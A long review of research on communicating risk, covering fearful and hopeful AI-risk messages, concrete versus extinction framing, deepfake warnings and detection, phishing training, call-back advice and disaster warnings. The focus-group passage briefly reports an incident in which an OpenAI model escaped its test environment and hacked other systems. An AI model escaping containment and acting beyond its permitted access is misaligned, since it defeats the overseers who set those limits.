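The experiments also don't show whether one danger crowds out another when people have to act. People can easily worry about two hazards at once, but a household that spends a Saturday preparing for one can't spend the same Saturday preparing for the other. Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes, including whether people signed a petition, but none concerned household preparation.

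### Fearful and hopeful articles

Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, compared fearful and hopeful messages about AI risk in an experiment with 1,200 Americans and posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum. Three groups each read an article and a fourth served as the control. All three articles explained that future AI might cause a catastrophe, either because someone misused it or because it got out of control. The fearful article dealt only with the risks, the hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

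| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Perceived risk | Highest after the fearful article, then the mixed, then the hopeful |
| Support for a federal AI regulator | Higher than in the control group after all three, with no significant difference among them |
| Support for a six-month pause in some AI development | Strongest effect from the fearful article |
| Intention to read or talk about AI risk in the next six months | Slightly higher after the fearful and hopeful articles |

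The fearful article raised the share of people who rated the risk extremely high from 2% to 9% and cut the share who rated it extremely low to a third of the control group's.

Average support for regulation was highest for the hopeful article, but the differences among the three articles could easily be due to chance. An automatic summary on the same forum page nevertheless credits the hopeful article with greater support. Greater fear was associated with more support for regulation. The hopeful article seems to have made up for arousing less fear by being more credible and by convincing readers that regulation would work. This belief, called response efficacy, also mattered most in Bigsby and Albarracín's pooled experiments.

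Johanna tested only one article of each kind, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results, as a reader from the Existential Risk Observatory pointed out. According to the post, the study also tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Lightspeed Grants provided funding.

### The case for concrete harms

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners shouldn't lead with extinction in any tone. They reason that governments regulate when voters treat an issue as important, and three years of prominent extinction warnings haven't produced a mass movement. They attribute this to people avoiding reminders of their own death, underestimating exponential growth, and engaging more readily with things that relate to their own lives. A parent can easily picture a child being harmed by a chatbot, but nobody has lived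 through an AI takeover. After news reports in August 2025 about a teenager's suicide, Google searches for "AI suicide" rose far above those for "AI extinction", and searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time.

They then expect concern about everyday harms to lead to rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. A law passed because of suicides linked to chatbots might require safety tests and outside audits and impose legal liability, all of which would apply to more dangerous systems too.

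A survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested which themes move people. It used 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed each person 15 random sets of four. For each set, people picked the messages most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, and those about extinction scored lowest.

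This method forces people to choose between messages, so it can rank the messages but can't show that any of them works. One of the 18 would rank first even if none of them would get a person to sign anything. The experiment also had no control group that saw no message.

The psychological part of the argument is weaker than the ranking. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they have no direct experimental evidence for these mechanisms in the case of AI, and Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophe do change beliefs. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is also a difficult case for the argument because it influenced the public by showing mass death. Trippenbach and colleagues reply in a footnote that audiences in 1983 knew of Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities, so the danger wasn't abstract to them. They also admit that the hoped-for effect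 on catastrophic risks is uncertain, since a campaign about chatbots and children might lead only to parental controls.

"Concrete" here means close to everyday life, which isn't the same as hazard-specific. A message that AI threatens jobs names a harm but may not explain how it would affect a particular reader or what to do about it. Jobs had the highest score of any theme for political action. Yet people in focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

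Concrete and catastrophic messages may work better together. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that a consultancy held in July and August 2026. The first script moved from current problems to catastrophic risks and relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. The second replaced those warnings with a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others. Participants then found catastrophic risks much more plausible, but the consultancy had also changed other parts of the script and didn't assign people to scripts at random. Participants in the first round supported the proposed safety rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so winning their support may not have required alarming them.

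### Why the results differ

Fearful messages raised perceived risk the most, hopeful messages did at least as well as fearful ones at raising support for regulation, and job loss was a more persuasive reason to act than extinction. These results differ largely because the researchers measured different things. In the Oxford experiment, the ranking of the articles changed from one question to the next, even though the same people answered every question after reading the same articles. Support for a pause may depend on how great people think the danger is, and support for a regulator on whether they think regulation works. However, the three articles didn't differ significantly in their effect on support for regulation, so the change in ranking may not reflect a real difference.

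The results of the Oxford experiment and the ranking of 18 messages are compatible because Johanna kept the hazard the same and changed the tone, while Trippenbach and colleagues changed the hazard. A hopeful article about extinction could be more effective than a fearful one but less effective than a message about jobs.

A message's appeal is also different from its effect on beliefs. People already think job losses are likely, so a message about jobs can appeal strongly to them but change their beliefs little. A message about extinction appeals to them less, but their beliefs about extinction have more room to change, so it could rank last in appeal and still change minds.

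*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether messages about jobs mobilise people, in a late 2024 experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some participants read a pessimistic, optimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation by a fictitious politician, and a control group read nothing. The pessimistic statement warned of fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. It raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from a base of 64%, but had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign by 3 to 3.5 percentage points.

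None of the statements made people think their own jobs were more at risk. People can want a law to protect workers in general without feeling threatened themselves, but according to both models of fear appeals, they won't prepare unless they feel personally vulnerable.

In another experiment, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 American adults forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive, ranging from 2026 to 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, nearer dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs but didn't meaningfully change their support for retraining or a universal basic income. Jobs may still be a better theme than extinction, since neither experiment compared the two, but the ranking probably overstates how much a message about jobs gets people to do.

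The researchers' interests may also explain why the results differ. Advocates, or people working for them, ran Georgiadis's surveys, the Harvard study and the three-minute pilot, which reported large rises in concern but had no control group. Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and a campaign agency, Blue State. They want the public to press for AI regulation and so have a stake in finding a message that works, but their result is unwelcome to campaigners who had relied on warnings of extinction. Hoes and Gilardi, Hou's team and Battiston's team are academic researchers who weren't promoting a message. Their experiments found smaller or more mixed effects, though this may also be because they used better comparisons.

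### What nobody measured

None of these studies measured household preparation or tracked participants' anxiety after the session ended. No other experiment published in 2026 appears to have done either.

The closest thing to a measure of behaviour is the petition that Battiston's team put on Change.org. Almost 43% of respondents said they intended to sign, but about 3% of the sample did. The link appeared only at the end of the survey, and signing was public, which may have put some people off. Even so, measuring intentions alone would have overstated action about fourteenfold. The Oxford experiment relied on intentions, and the ranking of 18 messages relied on people's guesses about what would make them act. Battiston's team couldn't match signatures to the statements people had read, so the effect of a message on actual signing is unknown.

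Their study is also the only one of these with a follow-up survey. About two months later, the team surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining difference between the groups in their demand for government intervention. Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government happened in between, and either could have overwhelmed the effect of a short text. People need to remember a preparedness message through such events if they are to maintain their supplies, for example by replacing batteries the next year.

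People have argued about whether messages about AI risk cause anxiety, but there is little evidence. Under the summary of Georgiadis's study, one reader objected to counting it as a success when more people "have a new nightmare to stress them out". The reply was that people handle such emotions well, that they have a right to know, and that nobody seemed to have been very stressed by the information. The study hadn't checked whether participants were stressed. In September 2026, after extinction warnings from people inside the industry, two therapists described more clients with anxiety about AI in CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026). They recommended following less AI news and focusing on what one can control, but none of their tips was a way to prepare. Their impressions can't show that the warnings caused the anxiety, and they thought much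 of it came from the job market.

There is a little evidence on whom people hold responsible. Hou and colleagues asked people to rank the user, the developer and the AI system by how responsible each was when something went wrong, for example when a restaurant's chatbot gave a customer false information about allergies. The Doomsday packet didn't change where people ranked users or developers. But blame for a past mistake differs from a duty to prepare, and the packet gave no instructions for readers to follow at home.

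### A public that is already worried

In late September 2026, 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A larger share worried about people using AI to harm others, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. A Politico poll described in Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity and 48% favoured a pause. In Britain, a King's College London survey reported in ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* found that 41% of people are afraid of AI and 48% would rather avoid it.

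Some of this concern may be temporary, because Politico's poll ran from 13 to 15 September, when warnings from current and former Anthropic employees were in the news. But concern was rising well before then. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reported that 55% of Americans in March expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year.

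CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but would rather slow AI development than stop it. Most also think their country needs AI to compete.

Another general warning would therefore add less now than in 2023, when more than 90% of the people surveyed by the Existential Risk Observatory did not list AI as a likely cause of extinction. At Harvard, people new to the subject changed their views most, and there are fewer such people now. A warning might still make AI a higher priority. In the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey of June 2025, many people were worried about AI but ranked it as a lesser problem than war, climate change and unemployment.

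People's worries also don't match the hazards they can prepare for. Stored water and a torch would help after a cyberattack on the grid, but they wouldn't protect an election. Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* reports that in Chapman University's 2026 survey of American fears, 51.9% were afraid of AI harming the political process and 49.7% of its effect on the economy. Both fears ranked above cyberterrorism, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026).

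A hazard-specific message could connect this general worry to something a household can do. Van Bavel's experiment on computer security suggests that the advice in such a message would matter more than the warning about the threat. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment for AI, in which one group would read only a warning, a second only the steps to take, and a third both.

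## General and specific warnings about AI-made deception

Researchers have compared general and specific messages more directly for AI-made deception than for any other hazard. This deception includes cloned voices, generated images and *deepfakes*, which are videos created or altered by computer to show someone saying or doing something they never did. A *general warning* tells people that false or AI-made content exists, but not which item is false or how to check.

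Some experimenters have instead labelled particular false items, while others have taught people how to check for themselves. Somebody has to examine an item before it can be labelled. That is feasible for a video that millions of people will see, but not for a phone call that has just begun, so people need a way to check for voice fraud themselves.

### Suspicion and discrimination

People can reject more fakes because they have become suspicious of everything, or because they have become better at telling fakes from real recordings. These invented numbers show the difference:

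| | Real clips believed | Fakes believed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a general warning | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.84 |
| After the warning | 70 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.78 |

With this warning, people accepted ten fewer fakes as real, but they also rejected ten more real clips. An experiment that showed people only fakes would measure just the first effect, so the warning would look like a success.

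The last column gives *d′* ("d-prime"), which measures how well people tell real clips from fakes. (It is different from the d that measured the effects of fear appeals.) It is the gap between the two rates of belief after each is converted to its position on a bell curve, written as z. Someone who believes real and fake clips equally often has a d′ of zero. Before the warning, d′ is z(0.80) − z(0.50) = 0.842 − 0, or about 0.84. Afterwards it is z(0.70) − z(0.40) = 0.524 + 0.253, or about 0.78. The warning made people more suspicious but no better at telling real clips from fakes.

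### What general warnings do

*The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two online experiments run with Americans in 2020. In the first, 1,396 people watched an actor play a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake of it. Above the video, some people in each group also saw a warning that computer scientists were increasingly worried about deepfakes, which could make people appear to say things they had never said.

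Everyone then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they agreed that the video was a deepfake. The warning raised this rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 points for the real video. It therefore made people more suspicious of both videos, with no sign that it helped them tell real videos from fake ones. The difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that the warning made people worse at telling them apart.

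The second experiment used a real clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The 1,925 participants all knew his party, so the promise might well have surprised them. Although the warning about deepfakes was true, it raised the share who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24.2% to 34.6%. It also made people 14.1 percentage points less likely to say, correctly, that Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion.

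But the warning appeared directly above the clip, so viewers might reasonably have taken it as a hint about that clip. A public campaign would usually reach people days or weeks before they saw a suspicious video. Ternovski and colleagues didn't measure how long the doubt lasted, and they cautioned that other ways of informing people about deepfakes might not have this effect.

They also recount a case outside the laboratory in which misplaced suspicion did harm. Police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of faking a video of high-school cheerleaders vaping. The arresting officer had relied on his "naked eye", and video forensic experts later found no evidence of manipulation.

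*Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2021) compared a general warning with labels on particular items. The experiment, run in May 2017, used written headlines and did not test how convincing AI fakes are, but it remains the cleanest comparison. It recruited 2,994 Americans and showed most of them six false and three true political headlines. Some people first read a general warning modelled on one that Facebook had used. Others saw a fact-checkers' tag under four of the false headlines. People rated each headline's accuracy on a four-point scale.

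| Message | Change in belief in false headlines | Change in belief in true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| "Disputed" tag | −0.24 | None detected |
| "Rated false" tag | −0.34 | None detected |

The "Rated false" tag cut the share of people who believed a false headline from 29% to 16% without making them doubt true headlines. Adding the general warning to a tag didn't make the tag work better. The general warning included tips for identifying false news, so a lack of advice can't fully explain its small effect.

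In autumn 2022 another team tested a wider range of messages on about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, tips on judging the news, or news coverage of misinformation, then rated true and false statements. The team had also redesigned each type of message to avoid making people distrust everything, for example by adding that misinformation is less common than people think.

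Five of the six messages reduced Americans' belief in false statements, by 0.14 to 0.37 points on a four-point scale. But four of the six also reduced their belief in true statements, by 0.10 to 0.13 points. In Poland, four messages reduced belief in true statements, while only the two fact-checks reduced belief in false ones. None of the messages had a significant effect in Hong Kong. The redesigned messages did no better than the originals, and only the fact-checks in the United States improved people's ability to tell true statements from false ones.

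When the team surveyed the Americans again a week later, all of these effects had disappeared. The harm from a single general warning is therefore less worrying, but one leaflet or advert also won't protect anyone for long. People who hear about deepfakes in the news every week may react differently, but none of these experiments tested that.

### How well people detect current fakes

Recent tests suggest that people often can't reliably see or hear that something is fake, even when they are paying attention, so a general warning may not be enough.

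Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 16 recorded scam-call openings to 22 people. The scripts covered bank fraud, tax fraud, a lottery and a prize. Human actors recorded half of the clips, and commercial voice software generated the other half from the same scripts. Listeners told human from AI voices correctly only 37.5% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Most listeners mistook six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI.

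Bhatti and colleagues report a d′ of about zero, although accuracy that far below 50% implies a negative value. With only 22 listeners, the safest conclusion is that they couldn't tell the difference. The study also used generic voices rather than copies of people the listeners knew. Such copies might be easier to detect, or harder because they sound familiar.

*I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026), a study from December 2025, is a little more encouraging. In it, 47 people judged recordings that were authentic, partly synthetic or fully synthetic. They never correctly classified the fully synthetic speech, but they took it for partly synthetic, so they had noticed something wrong, which would be enough to make someone hang up the phone. However, these listeners had volunteered to judge recordings, and a parent who hears a daughter crying isn't listening for flaws.

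People may be easier to deceive with a fake of someone they know. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), viewers wrongly rejected 28% of genuine videos of unfamiliar people but only 10% of genuine videos of familiar ones. The researchers also recorded brain activity and eye movements and found no sign that viewers had unconsciously registered the fakes. If the same holds for voices, people will be least suspicious of callers who sound like someone they know, and fraudsters have most reason to imitate those voices.

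General warnings can still help somewhat. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) cites an experiment in which warnings doubled people's ability to identify deepfakes, though almost 80% of people still failed.

### Advice on spotting flaws

One response is to tell people what to look for. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, tested this on 1,200 Americans and analysed data from 1,112 of them. Their tips described five kinds of mistake in AI-generated images, such as merged fingers, skin that looks too perfect, garbled text and shadows that fall the wrong way. One group read the tips, and another read them beside example images. Other groups played a game based on the same images, practised with feedback, or read how image generators work. Everyone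 then judged five real and ten fake images.

| | Fakes identified | Real images accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.3% | 84.0% | 1.28 |
| Written tips | 68.8% | 83.0% | 1.44 |
| Tips with example images | 74.3% | 80.0% | 1.49 |

The d′ values here come from the groups' average rates, so they are approximate. They show a gain in discrimination, which the general warnings mostly did not produce. The game, the practice with feedback and the explanation of the technology didn't significantly improve detection.

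The data can't rule out that the tips made people distrust real images, although Geissler and colleagues conclude that they didn't. Among people who saw the example images, acceptance of real images fell by four points, with a confidence interval from a small gain to a loss of about nine points. After two weeks, the group with example images identified 68.4% of fakes and the untrained group 63.5%, a difference that was no longer significant. By then the gap in d′ had shrunk from about 0.21 to 0.08.

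Even if people remember such advice, it can go out of date. A tip about merged fingers works only while image generators merge fingers, and developers have good reason to fix mistakes that people notice. Geissler's team used DALL-E 3 to generate training images and included images from DALL-E 3 and Midjourney in the test. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn the flaws of those systems, but not that the lesson will carry over to later ones.

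This has partly happened already with voices. Listeners in Bhatti's study relied on pauses, filler words and emotion to recognise a human speaker, but the researchers had written "uh" and "um" into the scripts, so the AI voices hesitated too. Someone who has learned that AI voices sound flat and never stumble is worse off than someone who has learned nothing, because they will take a convincing stumble as evidence that the caller is human. A government that updates its web page when a tip stops working can't change what people remember from a leaflet they read two years ago.

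### Training against scams and phishing

Employers have far more experience than governments in training people to resist deception. Most of this training is against *phishing*, the use of fraudulent emails to get people to click a link or hand over a password. Many employers send their staff harmless imitations of these emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks.

The largest recent trial of phishing training found little benefit. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, 2025) randomly assigned training to more than 19,500 employees of a California healthcare organisation and sent them ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months. The training cut the failure rate by only 1.7%, according to Witts (*Phishing Training Falls Short*). Mirian told the broadcaster KPBS (*Study concludes cybersecurity training doesn't work*, 2025)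 that people who had just taken the annual course were as likely to click as those who had taken it up to a year before. Some trained employees clicked more than untrained ones.

A likely reason is that people barely looked at the material. HR Dive reported that about 75% spent a minute or less on the training page and a third closed it straight away. The trial is a good guide to what happens when an organisation pushes advice at busy people, as a public campaign does, but a weaker guide to what happens when people study the advice.

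*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a much more favourable result. Employees who kept receiving simulated scam emails with immediate feedback became 52% less susceptible within six to eight months. But that figure measures a fall over time, so Ho's comparison of trained and untrained staff is stronger evidence of the training's effect. Few governments could also send the public a fake scam every month.

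The content of the training page seems to matter too. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 simulated campaigns that a large American university sent to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. By their main estimate, clicking on one fake email and seeing the training page made an employee 7.1 percentage points more likely to click on the next one, after allowing for some people clicking more than others. Pages that urged people to report suspicious emails and pages that appealed to emotion largely removed this effect. Pages that showed the email again with its suspicious features marked made it slightly worse.

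This is weak evidence for telling people what to do instead of what to notice, because each of the 17 emails came with its own page, so differences among the emails could explain part of the pattern. The emails also predate today's language models, which can write phishing emails without the clumsy phrasing that used to give them away.

In a different approach, *inoculation*, people learn to resist manipulation by practising on weakened examples of it. *ShieldUp!* (Roy, G and Mukherjee, 2025) tested a mobile inoculation game on 3,000 people in India. The game put players in situations such as a fake job offer, then explained how the fraudster had used urgency, false authority or small requests that grew. One group played it for about 15 minutes, a second spent about ten minutes on ordinary scam-awareness videos and safety tips, and a third played an unrelated game.

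Everyone then judged five scams and five genuine offers. The people who had played the scam game identified the most scams, and the awareness material helped less. Both kinds of training at first made people more suspicious of genuine offers such as cashback rewards. When the researchers tested those two groups again 21 days later, that suspicion had faded, but the players were still better at recognising scams. A public campaign should aim to teach a lasting skill without causing lasting distrust, and none of the general warnings described above did this.

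The researchers tested a game they had designed themselves, and the players knew they were taking a test. None of the scams involved a cloned voice. But the lesson should stay useful longer than a tip about spotting odd fingers in AI-generated images, because a fraudster who can copy a daughter's voice perfectly still has to ask the parent for money, and usually has to stop the parent from thinking it over.

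### Calling back on a known number

Other specific advice doesn't require people to detect anything. If a caller who sounds like your daughter or your bank asks for money, you hang up, dial a number you already had for them, and ask whether they called. You never have to judge the voice, so the advice works as well for a listener with a d′ of zero as for an expert, and it will remain as effective when voice software improves. You have to dial the number yourself because fraudsters can give you a false one or make a familiar one appear on your screen. A family password also avoids the need to judge the voice.

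Calling back also reduces the harm of wrongly doubting a real message. Romney's viewers were left with a false belief when they doubted a real video, but a parent who doubts a daughter's real request for money can confirm it with a two-minute phone call and then send the money.

The advice can also fail because the daughter may not answer, and the fraudster may have already said that her phone is broken or that the police have taken it. The parent must remember the advice while frightened, too. No published trial appears to have tested whether people given call-back advice follow it when a cloned voice asks them for money, so the case for it rests mainly on logic. Hydari's finding about reporting is the nearest evidence, since reporting also leaves the judgment to someone better placed to make it.

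The advice fits what some people already do. LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues (2025), in *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults*, held focus groups with 37 people aged 65 or over, who often relied on people they trusted to help them recognise a scam. Voice cloning exploits that trust, but a parent who would naturally ring a son about a strange call already knows most of the recommended routine.

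Calling back helps much less with a video of a politician, since viewers have no number to ring. They can instead search for the image or look for other reports of the event. Geissler and colleagues note that such checks can work but take time and effort, and that people must repeat them for every suspicious image. Few people will do that for everything they scroll past, but most households get so few urgent requests for money that they could check every one.

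Recognising a political deepfake may not be enough to prevent its harm. PsyPost describes experiments in the United States and the Netherlands in which deepfakes damaged politicians' reputations even among viewers who realised the videos were fake.

### When extra suspicion is worth its cost

Most of these experiments count doubt about real content as a failure. A defender of general warnings could reply that some doubt is worth having when most of what people encounter is fraudulent. Suppose that nine in ten unsolicited calls asking for money are frauds, that one in twenty news clips is fake, and that the rates of belief from the invented example apply to both.

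| | Fakes believed, before and after the warning | Real items rejected, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 calls asking for money | 450, then 360 | 20, then 30 |
| 1,000 news clips | 25, then 20 | 190, then 285 |

The same warning, with the same slight fall in d′, stops 90 frauds but makes people reject ten genuine calls. For news, it stops people believing five fakes but makes them reject 95 real clips.

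Whether a warning helps depends on how common fakes are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If *p* is the share of items that are fake, and the warning lowers belief in real and fake items equally, it does more good than harm when *p* × (harm from believing a fake) exceeds (1 − *p*) × (harm from rejecting something real). In this example, the warning about calls is worthwhile unless rejecting a genuine caller does more than nine times as much harm as falling for a fraud. The warning about news is worthwhile only if believing a fake clip does more than 19 times as much harm as rejecting a real one.

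For most political clips, a deepfake warning seems unlikely to prevent more harm than it causes. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes experiments with 5,724 Americans in 2020 that found little evidence that deepfakes were especially good at fooling voters. Deepfakes have improved since then, so believing one may now do more harm. But the three-country study argues that, for misinformation generally, even a small rise in distrust can do more damage than a warning prevents, because people see far more reliable news than false news.

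The defence therefore works best for a narrow warning about unexpected requests for money, where fraud is common and the losses can be large. Even there, the saving depends on people staying wary, and the Americans who saw general messages about misinformation had returned to normal within a week. A sender who has narrowed the warning that far could add one more sentence, "hang up and call back on a number you know". The ten genuine callers people would otherwise turn away would then get a call back.

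## Disaster warnings and terrorism alerts: what people did

Most of the experiments described so far measured what people believed or intended shortly after reading something. Disaster researchers more often ask people what they did, either during an event such as a flood or over years of living with the threat of terrorism. Although few of these studies have control groups and most rely on people's memories, they involve real households facing real dangers.

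### How people decide to protect themselves

Michael Lindell and Ronald Perry built the *protective action decision model* from research on how people responded to floods, hurricanes, volcanic eruptions and chemical accidents. *The Protective Action Decision Model* (2012) describes a process that starts when somebody notices a sign of danger. The sign may come from the environment, like the roar of a tornado, from other people, like neighbours packing their cars, or from an official warning. People can't see or hear some hazards, such as radiation, so somebody has to tell them. The public also can't see a hacker inside a power company's network before the power goes out.

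The person must then receive the message, pay attention to it and understand it. Before a tornado struck Saragosa, Texas, an English-language radio station broadcast warnings, but the warnings did not reach residents who listened to Spanish-language stations.

The person then draws on beliefs about the threat, about the actions that might protect against it, and about the people and organisations involved, including whether the sender is competent and honest and whose job protection is. The person uses these beliefs to work through five questions, which the table applies to the three-day checklist and the full grid message from the first section.

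| Question | Three-day checklist | Full grid message |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a real threat? | Unspecified "emergencies" | Attackers can use AI to break into the grid's computers |
| Do I need to protect myself? | Services may be interrupted | Power may fail without warning, then taps, phones and card payments |
| What can I do? | Store water and food, and keep a torch, radio and cash | The same, plus join the Priority Services Register |
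| Which action is best? | No comparison | No comparison, but a reason for most items |
| Do I need to act now? | No date | "This week" |

People who can't answer a question look for more information and then come back to it. People may answer all five and still be unable to act, for instance because they have no car or their family is scattered across town. Not everyone takes every step, and a very credible source can get people to evacuate without explaining why.

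Unlike the models of Rogers and Witte, this model also includes timing. Timing is a particular problem for preparedness messages because it is seldom possible to predict when the danger will arrive. An earthquake forecast, for example, might give a 67% chance of a damaging earthquake in the next 30 years. Lindell and Perry argue that people without a deadline put off acting and follow the subject passively until a threat is close or the disaster has happened. The grid message sets a deadline, but readers who ignore it face no consequences.

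### Checking before acting

People rarely act on a warning at once. They first check it and talk with others, for example by turning on the television, ringing a relative or looking to see what the neighbours are doing. Researchers call this *milling*.

An incomplete message prolongs milling because people have to find the missing answers themselves. Notices about contaminated water often tell people to boil their drinking water, but not whether to boil water for making ice, brushing their teeth or rinsing vegetables. In a fast-moving emergency, people can keep searching until it is too late to protect themselves.

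Before an emergency, a family loses very little by spending a week discussing whether to store water. But without a deadline, they may never look for the information missing from a vague message about AI, so they are more likely to forget the message than to investigate it.

Officials sometimes withhold advice because they worry about frightening people. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, British police chiefs released a film and leaflet advising the public to "run, hide, tell" in a gun attack. Denmark gave no such advice, largely because of this worry. But panic is rare, according to Lindell and Perry's review, and people respond badly to disasters more often because they lack information than because they reason badly.

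### What a warning needs to contain

Dennis Mileti, John Sorensen, Jeannette Sutton and other disaster researchers have identified five things a warning needs to tell people: who is sending it, what the hazard is and what it will do, where it will strike, when people must act by, and how they should protect themselves.

In *Comprehensive Testing of Imminent Threat Public Messages for Mobile Devices* (2014), Bean, Liu and colleagues, including Mileti and Sutton, tested which of an alert's five parts matter most. They showed volunteers a long alert about an imminent disaster, either complete or with one part missing. The table gives the share of each group that scored above the median for all participants.

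| Version of the alert | Understood what to do | Understood the risk | Felt it applied to them | Inclined to mill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 52% | 55% | 50% | 46% |
| Without the protective action | 17% | 60% | 54% | 66% |
| Without the hazard | 47% | 33% | 33% | 50% |

Leaving out the source, the location or the time made no clear difference.

This is the most direct evidence so far on the two choices that define a preparedness message: whether to name the hazard and whether to name the protective action. People still mostly understood what to do when the message left out the hazard, as a generic checklist does, but fewer felt that it concerned them. When the message left out the protective action, as a threat-only message does, they felt just as much at risk but didn't know what to do, and more of them wanted to look for information first.

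Unlike preparedness messages, these alerts described a danger less than an hour away, and even the version that named no hazard told people where and when to act. A three-day checklist gives readers less reason to think it concerns them. The disasters were also hypothetical, so the experiment measured how inclined people were to mill, not whether they did.

Bean and colleagues then surveyed people in Boulder, Colorado, about the severe flood there in September 2013. Among people who had received a phone alert, those who remembered getting more information about what to do understood the messages better and felt more at risk. But only information about when the flood would come was associated with avoiding flood areas sooner. Fear was unrelated to how quickly people checked the local news or began avoiding those areas, which fits the weak link between fear and action in the fear-appeal experiments.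 More than a quarter of recipients didn't think the alert, which referred only to "this area", was meant for them.

Phone alerts in the United States were then limited to 90 characters. The team found that people interpreted messages this short differently depending on whether the hazard was a radiological incident, a gunman or a tsunami, probably because they fell back on what they already believed about each one. These differences largely disappeared when messages were 1,380 characters long. A later article, *Milling and Public Warnings* (Wood, Mileti and colleagues, 2018), reported that longer messages also made people less inclined to search for confirmation. People's beliefs about AI vary widely, so a slogan about it will probably mean different things to different readers.

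Order matters in long messages too. Many people in the interviews and focus groups were confused when the instructions came before the description of the hazard. One person, told where to go, complained, "I have no idea why until the end of the message." A leaflet that opens with a shopping list could confuse readers in the same way.

Weather services also have to choose how to describe a hazard. A conventional warning gives the wind speed, while an *impact-based warning* describes the wind's effects, such as fallen trees and power cuts. In their study of public information about wildfire smoke, Fox and colleagues (2025) treat the hazard, its impacts and the recommended actions as three separate parts of a message. In a New Zealand experiment published in 2018, Sally Potter and colleagues found that describing a storm's impacts made people more concerned and helped them understand what it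 could do, but didn't strengthen their intentions to protect themselves. Together with the results of removing the protective action from an alert, this suggests that a warning such as "hackers could cut off your water" should also tell people to store some.

### Seeing other people prepare

The same group of researchers also studied how people prepare long before an emergency. *Communicating Actionable Risk for Terrorism and Other Hazards* (Wood, Mileti and colleagues, 2012) used telephone interviews with 3,300 American households between April 2007 and February 2008. The response rate was 35%, and 2,772 households gave complete answers. Interviewers asked whether people had made an emergency plan, stockpiled supplies, bought protective items such as gas masks or duct tape, or copied important documents. On average, people had taken 1.2 of these four steps, whatever their reason for taking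 them.

Interviewers also asked which of these steps people had received information about, and which they knew other people had taken. Wood's team then used path analysis, a set of linked regressions that estimates how strongly each factor predicts the next while holding the others constant. These are the direct effects on how many steps people had taken:

| Factor | Standardised effect |
|---|---|
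| Knowing others who had prepared | 0.33 |
| Believing that the steps work | 0.18 |
| Having received information about the steps | 0.17 |
| Knowing how to prepare and protect oneself | 0.14 |
| Milling | 0.09 |

An effect of 0.33 means that people who scored one standard deviation higher on knowing others who had prepared scored a third of a standard deviation higher on preparing. Both scales ran from 0 to 4 and scores on them varied by about the same amount, so for each additional kind of step people had seen others take, they had taken about a third of a step more. People who knew others who had prepared also tended to believe more strongly that preparing works. The model explained 38% of the variation in how much people had prepared.

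Wood and colleagues concluded that campaigns should emphasise what to do rather than the risk, and should encourage people who have already prepared to tell others what they've done. The evidence for the first recommendation is indirect. Their model included no measure of information about risk, or of how much risk people perceived, so they couldn't use it to compare messages about risk with messages about what to do.

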